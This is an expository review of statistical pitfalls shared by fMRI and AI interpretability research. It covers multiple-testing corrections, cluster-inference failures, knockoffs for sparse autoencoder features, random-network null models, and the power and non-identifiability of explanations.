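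At an uncorrected threshold of 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels were significant, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight on average. The excess is not very surprising, because the researchers had blurred the images, which makes false positives cluster, and had not corrected for the similarity of successive images. No voxel remained significant when they applied either of two standard corrections for multiple testing, even with the permitted error rate raised from 0.05 to 0.25.

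The corrections were already available in every major software package. Bennett and colleagues report in the full paper that 74% of the relevant 2008 articles in the journal *NeuroImage* had used one, but only 9 of 42 researchers at a conference poster session had used one. Yeung (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, found a correction in 95.6% of 388 papers from 2017.

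Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment for *Go Figure*, a paper about how brain images should look. Bennett and colleagues could no longer find the original data, so the new team scanned another dead salmon, this time showing it a flashing checkerboard. Clusters again appeared in the uncorrected results and disappeared after correction.

Taylor and colleagues complain that people, mostly outside the field, keep citing the salmon study as proof that fMRI is unreliable, when the study was meant to show that researchers should correct for multiple testing. They blame the original paper's only picture, which shows the coloured voxels before correction rather than the empty map after it. They also warn that a cluster of noise can survive a proper correction. At a familywise error rate of 5%, about one dead salmon in twenty would still show false activation.

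### Bonferroni correction

The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive anywhere on the map. The simplest way to control it is the Bonferroni correction:

1. Choose an acceptable familywise error rate α, usually 0.05.
2. Divide α by the number of tests.
3. Report the locations whose p-values are no larger than the result.

For 50,000 voxels, the threshold is 0.05 / 50,000 = 0.000001. The method works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. A researcher who always uses it will report at least one false positive in at most 5% of studies. Because this error rate covers all the locations together, the researcher can make a separate claim about each reported location.

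The Bonferroni correction is valid under any kind of dependence between tests, because the sum of their false-positive probabilities is an upper limit on the chance of at least one false positive. Winkler, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power*, describe the correction as assuming independent tests, which is too strong. But dependence makes the correction stricter than it needs to be. Suppose the 50,000 voxels consist of 500 groups, and the 100 voxels in each group always have identical values. There are then only 500 distinct tests, so a threshold of 0.05 / 500 = 0.0001 would be enough. Bonferroni requires a p-value a hundred times smaller and will miss many real effects. Neighbouring voxels in a blurred brain image are similar but not identical, so the correction is also too strict for them, but to a lesser degree.

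### The maximum-statistic permutation test

A permutation test can measure the dependence from the data. Roels, Loeys and Moerkerke (2015) describe the version for a group average in *Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis*. With one map per person, it works as follows:

1. Compute the t-statistic for the group at every location.
2. Choose some of the people at random and reverse the sign of every number in their maps.
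3. Recompute the t-statistics and record only the largest one on the map.
4. Repeat the random reversal several thousand times.
5. Find the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed, and report the locations whose original t-statistics are above it.

If the true effect is zero and the scores are distributed symmetrically around it, a person's score of +2 could just as easily have been −2. Reversing the signs therefore produces maps that the study might have found with no effect anywhere. The test uses the maximum because a map contains at least one false positive exactly when its largest null statistic passes the threshold, as Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) explains.

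All the voxels in a person's map change sign together, so voxels that were similar before the reversal are still similar afterwards. In the example with 500 groups of identical voxels, the largest of the 50,000 statistics is the largest of 500 distinct ones, so the copies don't make the threshold stricter. The test supports the same claim about the reported locations as Bonferroni does, but it usually detects more.

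The same test can be applied to attribution maps by reversing signs input by input, though this is an inference from the procedure. Inputs that share a template should change sign together, because they are not independent. With four templates there are only 2⁴ = 16 sign patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06, and no component could reach 0.05 however many prompts each template has. The symmetry condition can also fail, since a component may have a large positive effect on a few inputs and a slight negative effect on the rest.

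### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Someone who is screening features for further study may not mind a few false positives among many real discoveries. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the reported discoveries, where a study that reports nothing counts as zero. Genovese, Lazar and Nichols introduced it to neuroimaging in *Thresholding of statistical maps in functional neuroimaging using the false discovery rate*, because corrections such as Bonferroni tended to miss too much. The standard way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

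1. Choose an acceptable rate q.
2. Sort the p-values of all V tests from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the p-value at rank i with i × q / V.
4. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is no larger than this limit, and report that location and all those ranked before it.

Winkler and colleagues illustrate it with 17 p-values and a q of 0.20. These are the seven smallest:

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
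|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0026 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.035 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.059 | 0.012 |
| 6 | 0.066 | 0.071 | 0.012 |
| 7 | 0.100 | 0.082 | 0.012 |

The procedure yields six discoveries, since every p-value from the seventh onwards is above its limit. Bonferroni with the same error rate of 0.20 yields two. When there is no effect anywhere, any discovery makes the false share 100%, so the FDR equals the familywise error rate, which is why this procedure also left no active voxels in the salmon scan.

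The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. This is a reasonable assumption for brain images, but less obviously so for network components, because one attention head may push towards an answer while another pushes against it. A stricter version, by Benjamini and Yekutieli, allows any dependence by dividing every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/V, which is about 11 for 32,000 features.

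A false discovery rate (FDR) applies to a whole set of discoveries, and the rate within part of that set may be very different. Suppose a researcher tests components for positive and negative effects on a model's answer and makes 1,000 discoveries, of which 950 are real and all positive. The 50 false ones are split evenly between positive and negative. Only 5% of all the discoveries are false, but so are all 25 of the negative ones, the components that seem to suppress the answer. Winkler and colleagues found that the error rate in one direction could approach 100%. They recommend controlling the FDR separately for each direction, although this doubles the risk of an error when there is no effect.

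The same problem arises if the researcher picks out one layer of the network or one region of the brain. *Permutation-based true discovery proportions for fMRI cluster analysis* (Andreella, Hemerik and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that gives a lower limit on the number of real discoveries in any subset of locations. With high confidence, the limits hold for all subsets at once, so they remain valid even if the researcher chose the subset after seeing the results.

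### Knockoffs for SAE features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used another method of controlling the FDR to find SAE features related to sentiment. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. From the 32,768 features of an SAE on the small language model Pythia-70M, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activity. This choice did not use the labels, so it was not double dipping.

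The method gives every feature a knockoff, an artificial copy that has the same statistical relationships with the other features but no connection to the labels beyond what the real features already carry. If X is the table of feature activity, with a row for each sentence, a column for each feature and the averages subtracted, the copies are

X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + E

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, which records how they vary together, and I is the identity matrix. S is a diagonal matrix that sets how much each copy differs from its original. E is random noise with covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S, chosen so that the copies have the same covariances with one another as the originals do. The formula does not use the labels.

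Enkhbayar then trained a single classifier to predict the sentiment from all 512 features and all 512 copies. The score of feature j compares the sizes of the two weights:

Wⱼ = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its copy|

If a feature adds no information about sentiment, its weight is as likely to be smaller than its copy's as larger, so its score is equally likely to be negative or positive. The number of scores below −t therefore gives an estimate of how many useless features score above t. The method picks the smallest t for which

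(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q

The added 1 matters when there are few discoveries, as *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) explains. With q = 0.1, it makes the method report either at least ten features or none.

With that q, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features passed. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment and the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The conclusion about the rest does not follow, because a feature can fail the test when its effect is real but weak, or when other features carry the same information, since the test measures what a feature adds to the others. Enkhbayar also takes the most negative scores as a sign of misleading features, but the method uses negative scores to measure ordinary noise.

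The paper also suggests that researchers could report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". An FDR of 10% supports only the weaker claim that the procedure produces no more than 10% false discoveries on average over many repetitions of the study, provided that its assumptions hold. A procedure that made no false discoveries in nine studies out of ten, and only false ones in the tenth, would have an FDR of 10%. In any one study, the chance that at least half of the discoveries are false could be as high as one in five.

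The most doubtful assumption is that the copies match the originals. The paper generates the copies from a normal distribution, although it claims to need no assumption of normality. Real SAE features are often exactly zero, whereas a normally distributed copy almost never is. One of the highest-scoring features was active on only 5% of sentences. The effect of this mismatch on the error rate is unknown, but a researcher could measure it by generating artificial labels from a known set of features and counting how many other features the method reports.

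The copies are also random, and Enkhbayar drew them only once, so another draw might produce a somewhat different selected set. *Aggregating Knockoffs for False Discovery Rate Control* (2019) proposes running the method several times with smaller values of q that add up to the original one, then combining the selected sets. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method shows only which features are associated with the labels, not which have a causal effect.

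### When everything differs from zero

All these methods control false positives, which can occur only at locations with no effect, but there may be hardly any such locations. Taylor and colleagues consider an exactly zero response unlikely anywhere in the brain's grey matter, and an exactly zero effect is just as unlikely for most components of a network. If every component has some effect, a researcher could report the entire network with an FDR of zero.

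Correcting for multiple testing only delays this. Suppose an attention head raises the probability of the right answer by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. Its expected t-statistic is

0.001 / (0.1 / √n) = 0.01 × √n

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so the Bonferroni correction requires a t-statistic of about 3.4 for each head. With 10,000 independent prompts, a head with an effect of a tenth of a percentage point would typically have a t-statistic of 1, which is below the threshold. Its t-statistic would reach the threshold with 115,000 prompts and rise to 10 with a million, although the effect would be the same size.

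The objection is strongest when there are many independent inputs. With a few dozen templates, a test against zero can still fail, which is useful because it shows that the data do not establish even the direction of the effect.

The solution is to test against the smallest effect that would matter. If that minimum is δ, the null hypothesis becomes that the true average is δ or less, and the test statistic is

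t = (mean − δ) / standard error

The table shows three invented heads, each tested on 10,000 independent prompts with a standard error of 0.001. The researcher has decided that an average change of less than one percentage point is too small to matter, so δ = 0.01.

| Mean change in probability | t against zero | t against 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 6 | −4 |
| 0.011 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.050 | 50 | 40 |

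All three heads easily pass the test against zero, but only the one with a mean of 0.050 passes the test against the minimum. The result for the head with a mean of 0.011 is inconclusive. For the head with a mean of 0.006, the data are good evidence that the effect is below the minimum, which a test against zero cannot show. Under the test against the minimum, more prompts help separate important heads from unimportant ones instead of making every head significant.

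The corrections for multiple testing still apply. Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg work unchanged on the new p-values. For the permutation test, the researcher subtracts δ from every score before reversing signs. Detecting negative effects as well requires a second test against −δ.

The researcher should choose δ based on the purpose of the study, since statistics cannot determine it. For example, δ could be the smallest change in error rate that would affect a decision to deploy the model. The researcher should fix it before seeing the scores, because afterwards it is easy to set δ just below the score of a favourite component. A head that changes the probability by 0.5 on one prompt in a hundred and has no effect on the rest has a mean effect of only 0.005, so it would fail the test in the table. If rare effects matter, the researcher should also estimate their prevalence.

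Any choice of δ can be disputed, so readers also need the effect sizes and their uncertainty for all components, including those that failed. Taylor and colleagues recommend colouring brain maps by estimated effect size and fading the voxels below the threshold instead of deleting them. In their scan of the second salmon, many voxels had fairly high test statistics, but the estimated responses were small and the faint pattern around those voxels was unrelated to the fish's anatomy.

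## Clusters of false positives and tests on null data

The corrections described so far apply to tests of single locations. Most fMRI studies instead test groups of neighbouring voxels, and for two decades they mostly relied on formulas for how large such a group could be by chance. In 2016, three researchers checked those formulas on scans with no effect to detect. Interpretability researchers run a similar check when they apply their methods to networks with random weights.

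### How cluster inference works

The reasoning, as Stelzer and colleagues explain it, is that noise is less likely to push two neighbouring voxels over a threshold than one. A large connected group of such voxels is therefore evidence of an effect, even if none of them would pass a Bonferroni correction alone. Cluster inference has four steps:

1. Choose a cluster-defining threshold, such as an uncorrected p-value of 0.01 or 0.001, and discard every voxel that fails it.
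2. Join the remaining voxels that touch one another into clusters, and count the voxels in each.
3. Calculate how large the largest cluster would tend to be if there were no effect anywhere.
4. Report the clusters that exceed the size chance would produce in only 5% of studies.

A significant cluster supports the claim that there is an effect somewhere inside it, but not that every voxel in it is active.

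The third step is the difficult one, because smoother noise forms larger clusters. Random field theory, the usual solution, treats the noise as a smooth random surface. It approximates the probability that a chance cluster has at least k voxels as

P(size ≥ k) = exp(−β × k^(2/3)), with β = (1.33 / average size)^(2/3)

The average size is the number of voxels expected to pass the threshold by chance, divided by the number of clusters they are expected to form. The second number depends on the smoothness of the noise. The table applies the standard formulas to 50,000 voxels, each 3 millimetres wide, with noise as smooth as a Gaussian filter 10 millimetres wide would make it. (It ignores the edges of the brain.)

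| | Threshold 0.01 | Threshold 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels that pass by chance | 500 | 50 |
| Clusters they form | 47 | 11 |
| Average size of a cluster | 11 voxels | 4 voxels |
| Size needed for a 5% familywise error rate | 144 voxels | 42 voxels |

These sizes are correct only if two assumptions about the noise hold. The first is that the correlation between two voxels falls with distance along a Gaussian curve. In the example, the correlation at distance d would be 2^(−2d²/10²), which is 0.25 at 10 millimetres and 0.004 at 20. If distant voxels are more strongly correlated than that, chance clusters will be larger than the formula predicts. The error matters more at the lenient threshold, where a round cluster must be about 20 millimetres across to count, compared with 13 at the strict one.

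The second assumption is that the noise is equally smooth everywhere. Suppose the software uses a smoothness of 10 millimetres for the whole brain, but the correct figure for a tenth of it is 15. The chance of a false cluster in that tenth should be about 0.5%, but by the same formulas it would be 3% at the strict threshold and over 6% at the lenient one.

### Three million analyses of resting brains

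Researchers had mostly tested these methods on simulated noise because scans are expensive, although real noise is hard to simulate. *Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016), the paper on which Mueller and colleagues were commenting, used public scans of 499 healthy people resting in scanners in Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu. Eklund and colleagues analysed the scans as if the people had been performing a task on an invented timetable. Some analyses tested whether a random group "responded" to the task, and others tested whether two random groups responded differently. Since nobody had performed any task, every analysis with a significant result counted as a false positive.

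They ran 3 million such analyses with SPM, FSL and AFNI, the three most common fMRI packages. At a nominal familywise error rate of 5%, single-voxel tests were valid but usually too strict, while cluster inference had error rates of up to 70%. That figure is the chance that an analysis of null data would report at least one cluster, not the share of published clusters that are false.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) looked for the cause of the false clusters. Their paper, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, was an earlier version of the study, with 396 people and a maximum error rate of 60%. They found that both of the parametric methods' assumptions were wrong. The correlation between voxels followed the assumed Gaussian curve at short distances but stayed too high at long ones. Smoothness, which was assumed to be constant, varied across the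 brain. False clusters were most common where smoothness was high, especially in the posterior cingulate, a region near the middle of the brain.

A permutation test avoids both assumptions. It works as it does for single voxels, except that the researcher records the largest cluster in each reshuffled map instead of the largest t-statistic. This estimates the size of chance clusters from the noise in the data, whatever shape that noise has. In comparisons of two groups, the test's false positive rate stayed at the intended 5%. The choice of method also affected results from real tasks. One cluster from a study of words and objects had a p-value of 0.018 by the formula and 0.249 by permutation.

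The 2015 version also tested a popular rule of thumb, which was to report any group of at least ten voxels with uncorrected p-values below 0.001. In most of the software, this rule produced a false cluster in 50 to 90% of analyses.

### How much of the literature was affected

The paper originally implied that its findings cast doubt on some 40,000 fMRI studies, and the press repeated the number. In *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016), the blogger Neuroskeptic collected headlines such as "A bug in fMRI software could invalidate 15 years of brain research". AFNI did have a bug, but it was a minor part of the problem. In *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017), Cox, Chen and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, compared the software before and after the fix. The bug had typically added three to five percentage points to the error rate at a threshold of 0.01, and one or two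 at 0.001.

Nichols wrote that he regretted the 40,000, which was an estimate of the whole fMRI literature. The NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) gives his attempt at a better figure:

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

The factors are the share of papers with original data, the share of those that corrected for multiple testing, the share of those that used clusters, and the share of those with a threshold of 0.01 or more lenient. By the same calculation, about 13,000 papers had not corrected for multiple testing at all, a worse problem than the one the study found. The journal at first declined to print a correction, saying it concerned interpretation and not fact, but later agreed.

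*Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) lowered the estimate to about 2,500 of 23,000 papers. Nobody can tell how many of those reached a wrong conclusion, because most of the data are not available for reanalysis. A large cluster with a p-value far below 0.05 might well survive a better method, but one that was only just under that threshold deserves little trust.

### The argument over thresholds

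In *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, Flandin and Friston (2017) replied that the failure occurred only at lenient thresholds and was unsurprising, because the formulas are approximations that become exact only as the threshold becomes stricter. They suggested that the threshold is probably too lenient if clusters contain more than one peak, and that 0.001 is usually strict enough. They repeated one of the two-group comparisons at that threshold and found acceptable error rates.

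Cox and colleagues objected to the emphasis on the maximum error rate of 70%. Most of the rates were between 20 and 40% at a threshold of 0.01, and between 5 and 15% at 0.001. They pointed out that the permutation test had also reached 40% in some one-group analyses.

So both sides agreed that cluster inference at 0.01 was unreliable but disagreed about how much that mattered. Calling the failure "confined" to lenient thresholds makes it sound rarer than it was, since 0.01 was the default in FSL and about 65% of studies using FSL kept it. SPM, which Friston's group develops, had a default of 0.001. But an error rate of 5 to 15% is still up to three times the method's nominal rate.

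Flandin and Friston's successful repeat also depended on voxel size. They used 3-millimetre voxels, whereas Eklund and colleagues had used the 2-millimetre default of SPM and FSL. Mueller and colleagues showed that smaller voxels lower the p-values, and noted that Friston and others had once recommended the 2-millimetre setting because it made the analysis "more sensitive".

A stricter final p-value threshold reduces false positives less than one might expect. In the 2018 study, formula-based analyses at a nominal error rate of 1% should have produced 20% as many false positives as those at 5%, but they produced about 69% as many.

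### An artefact that everyone shares

The high error rates of the permutation test needed a separate explanation. Flandin and Friston blamed the study's design, which gave everyone the same invented timetable. If resting signals drift the same way at the start of every scan, a timetable that happens to match the drift will seem to produce a response in the whole group. Eklund and colleagues therefore tried new timetables in 2018, including one with two invented tasks in a different random order for each person, but the error rates did not fall.

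They also tried transforming the data, reducing the influence of outliers and adding more corrections for head movement. None of these worked in every dataset. Then they mapped the false clusters. In the scans from Oulu, which had the highest error rates, many clusters lay along the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein over the top of the brain. Several people showed a significant "response" there to random timetables. The Oulu scans had voxels about twice the volume of those from Beijing, and larger voxels are more susceptible to noise from pulse and breathing.

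The one-group permutation test relies on scores being symmetric around zero when there is no real response. An artefact, such as one caused by a vein, breaks that condition if it pushes most people's scores in the same direction. The test then correctly detects that the average differs from zero, but the difference doesn't come from a real response. Adding more people would only make the result more significant.

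In comparisons between two groups, the artefact cancelled because both groups had the same veins. In one-group tests, the researchers had to remove it from the data. For Beijing and Cambridge, standard cleaning software and two-sided tests were enough. For Oulu, they also had to retrain the software on hand-labelled noise from ten people at that site. The formula-based method they tested still had too many false positives on the cleaned data.

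### Shared artefacts in attribution maps

Something similar could happen when researchers pool attributions, although this is an inference. Language models often have unusually large activations at the first token of a prompt, whatever that token is. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle of the picture. An attribution method that multiplies activations or pixel values by a gradient may therefore give high scores to the first token or the centre of the image on almost every input, for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study.

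Suppose a researcher wants to know which tokens matter when a model lies. The researcher computes attributions for 100 prompts on which the model lies and 100 on which it is honest. The table gives invented averages for two positions, each with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Position | Mean when lying | Mean when honest | t-statistic, lying against zero | t-statistic, lying against honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
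| First token | 2.0 | 2.0 | 40 | 0 |
| Name of the person addressed | 0.3 | 0 | 6 | 4.2 |

In a map of the lying prompts alone, the first token dominates. Comparing the two sets of prompts removes it and leaves the position where they differ. Neither a correction for multiple testing nor a permutation test would remove it.

The comparison works only if the artefact is equally strong in both sets. If the lying prompts are longer, or open with a different kind of word, some of the artefact may remain. The comparison also removes everything else the two sets share, including real mechanisms. A component that the model needs for every answer, honest or not, would disappear along with the first token. The comparison can therefore support a claim about lying in particular, but not one about how the model answers questions.

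### Blobs made by stretching

The smoothness problem can also arise in saliency maps (again an inference). GradCAM, a popular saliency method, scores the cells of a coarse grid inside an image network, often 7 by 7. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, typically 224 by 224 pixels, by interpolating smoothly between cells. The resulting map has 50,176 pixels but at most 49 independent values. A single cell that scores high by chance becomes a smooth patch of about a thousand pixels, which looks like an object the network has detected.

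A Bonferroni correction for 50,176 pixels would be about a thousand times too strict, since there are only 49 scores to test. Treating the size of a patch in pixels as evidence would be too lenient, because any single high cell would look convincing. The simplest solution is to run the tests on the original grid. A permutation test on the stretched maps is also possible, as long as the software stretches every reshuffled map in the same way.

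Cluster inference makes no sense for many attributions because the units being scored have no meaningful neighbours. Pixels and tokens do, but attention head 5 is no closer to head 6 than to head 11, so the fact that high-scoring heads are numbered consecutively is not evidence of an effect.

### Saliency maps from random networks

A network with random weights is interpretability's closest equivalent to the resting-state brain scans used as null data in neuroimaging. A method meant to show what a network has learned should give different results for a trained network than for a random one.

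Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made this check well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and recomputed the saliency maps at each stage. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Those networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images.

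Maps made from plain gradients and from GradCAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, produced nearly the same map however many layers were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any network. The researchers concluded that such a method cannot help find faults in a model.

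For gradient times input, the correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to about zero almost immediately when the researchers compared signed scores, but the maps stayed similar when they ignored the signs. A bird was still recognisable after they had randomised many layers. The maps stay similar because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their attributions are zero for any network, and the shape of the digit always remains.

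Adebayo and colleagues did not test pooling, but it would not remove this effect. The average of the absolute values of such maps over aligned images, such as chest X-rays, would probably look like a chest even for a random network.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that a method can fail the check because of the images and the task rather than a flaw in the method. If a picture contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it. The researchers therefore made images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and produced a visibly different map for a random one, so it passed this version of the check, as did plain gradients.

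### Interpretable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of random copies of those models. The first had the weights from before training. The second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network. As a control, they fed random noise into the trained model in place of words.

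A language model wrote an explanation of each feature from example texts, then used it to try to tell which of several highlighted words had activated the feature. The feature's score measured how well the model did this. Across 100 features from each SAE, the scores for trained and random networks were often similar, particularly in the larger models. Scores for the control were close to chance.

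So a high score does not show that a feature reflects something the network learned. A random network still receives real text, in which each word is rare and has a meaning. If the network maps each word to a distinct pattern of activity, an SAE can find a feature for a word such as *because*, and "activates on the word *because*" is an accurate explanation of that feature.

A second measure did separate the networks. For each feature, the researchers calculated the entropy of its activity over tokens:

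H = −Σ p(token) × log₂ p(token)

where p(token) is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on that token. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it would if later layers held more abstract features. In the random ones it stayed low. Heap and colleagues accordingly do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models, only that average explanation scores are poor evidence of it.

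In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. In one version, the directions in the dictionary were random and fixed. In another, they could move, but had to stay at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. In the third, the patterns that activate each feature were random. If the standard measures reflect how well an SAE has learned a network's features, a normal SAE should easily beat these versions.

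| Measure | Partly random SAE | Normal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the network's activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Explanation score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts by changing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The small gaps are a serious problem for the measures, but they do not show that the dictionaries of normal SAEs are arbitrary. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to some other direction. In the network studied, which has 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The version with movable directions could therefore learn quite a lot.

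The researchers' other experiment avoids this ambiguity because it used artificial data built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones.

### Probes tested against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from the dead fish scan and repeats the demonstration on a network. The researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT with entirely random weights. In each layer, they found the main directions along which activity varied and correlated each one with the review's label, positive or negative. Without a correction for multiple testing, some of the correlations were significant. A probe trained to predict the label from the activity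 also did better than chance.

The researchers expect a standard correction to remove the correlations. The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss because it is real. Words such as "awful" predict a negative review, and a random network passes on enough information about the words in its input for a probe to use. The accuracy is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence that the network has learned about sentiment.

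The paper proposes comparing the trained network with many randomised copies. The researcher applies the same method to B copies and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

They tried this with 100 random copies on three kinds of probe:

| What the probe predicts | Against a simple baseline | Against random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review (BERT) | Every layer well above guessing | No layer significantly better |
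| Part of speech of a word (BERT) | Above always choosing the commonest answer | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place (Pythia-160m) | Far above guessing, even before the first layer | Final layers clearly better |

For places, the random copies kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers increased it slightly, and by the end of the network the trained model differed from the random copies by about 25 standard deviations. Most of the geographical information was therefore in the embeddings, but the later layers preserved and improved it.

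A non-significant result does not show that the layer lacks the information. The researchers make this point about parts of speech, which a probe can largely read from the words themselves. For sentiment, the trained network's advantage grew in later layers but never became significant.

The number of copies limits how small a p-value the test can produce. With 100 copies, the smallest possible is 1/101, or just under 0.01. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers requires 0.05/12, or about 0.004, which takes at least 239 copies. An option that needs fewer copies, borrowed from the maximum-statistic test, is to record the score of each copy's best layer and compare the trained network's layer scores with those.

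### What each null model tests

Randomising all the weights is one way to build a null model. The paper lists several others and stresses that each addresses a different question. The table adds the randomised SAE to the paper's list, and the wording of some questions is inferred from how the null model works.

| What the researcher changes | Question |
|---|---|
| All the weights | Does the result depend on training at all? |
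| All the weights except the embeddings | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| The weights of one block of layers | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| The orientation of the activity, by a random rotation | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
| The labels, by shuffling them | Is the link between activity and label stronger than chance? |
| The amount of training, by using an earlier version of the network | Did the network learn this after that point? |
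| The directions in an SAE | Does the result depend on what the SAE learned? |

A test can be useless if it uses the wrong null model. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed the problem with the random BERT, because its activity is related to sentiment. Rotating the activations can test a claim that one particular neuron detects sentiment, but not an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match.

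The choice of random weights also affects the comparison. Heap and colleagues found that random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the starting weights did. A researcher who used only the starting weights might credit training with a difference that came from the size of the weights.

### Why passing is a low bar

Training changes almost everything about a network, so beating a random copy shows only that the result has something to do with training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a low bar, and distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

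- **Estimation error:** the result would change with other data or another random seed, or after a proper correction for multiple testing.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the chosen type fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch:** the researcher measured one thing and made a claim about another.

The false clusters in fMRI were estimation errors. The vein was a mismatch, because the test measured a consistent signal but the claim would have been about brain activity. Applying these categories to fMRI is an inference. Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and null models catch many mismatches, but neither solves non-identifiability, which the paper considers the deepest problem.

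Its example is a system with an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the system's behaviour perfectly, and so does a circuit containing only B. Both would easily beat a random network. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help choose between them, because they are the same size.

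Intervening on the components helps distinguish the candidate circuits. If the researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the real system outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0, so it is incomplete. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result correctly. In a large network, though, researchers seldom know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

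A null model can also be matched more closely to the claim being tested. Resting scans were a good test of fMRI software because they contained everything in a normal scan except the task. A random network lacks far more than the mechanism in question, since it cannot produce a sentence. A better null model would be a network trained the same way except for the one thing the claim is about. Pfau and colleagues came close to this when they trained a skin-lesion network on data in which ink was equally common for every diagnosis. Retraining a large language model from scratch would usually cost too much, but a researcher could fine-tune two copies, only one of them on data that teaches the behaviour, and run the same analysis on both.

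## How results change with other inputs and other analyses

A null model can show that a result depends on what a network learned, but the result may still change with new data or with a different analysis that an expert would find equally acceptable. For example, a repeat of the study could score fresh prompts with the same attribution method, or score the same prompts with another method.

Suppose a component's scores vary across inputs with standard deviation s, and the average score shifts with standard deviation a from one acceptable analysis to the next. If repeats change both the n inputs and the analysis, the variance of the average is

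s²/n + a²

Adding inputs shrinks only the first term. With s = 1 and a = 0.1, the choice of analysis accounts for a fifth of the variance with 25 inputs and four fifths with 400. A standard error from a single analysis omits the second term.

### Power and exaggerated effects

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect. A study with low power misses most real effects and exaggerates the ones it finds. Suppose a component's true mean score is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 1 across independent inputs, and a researcher tests it at the usual threshold of 0.05.

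| Inputs | Standard error | Smallest mean that passes | Power | Average size of the means that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 98% | 0.20 |

With 25 inputs, a sample can pass only if its mean is nearly double the true mean or higher, and the samples that pass overstate the true mean by a factor of 2.5 on average. This is the same bias as in double dipping, but it can occur with only one location. It arises whenever researchers publish only the results that passed.

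Low power also makes a significant result less likely to be true. Suppose one in ten tested effects is real and the false positive rate is 5%. Then 64% of significant results are real at 80% power, but only 15% are at 8% power.

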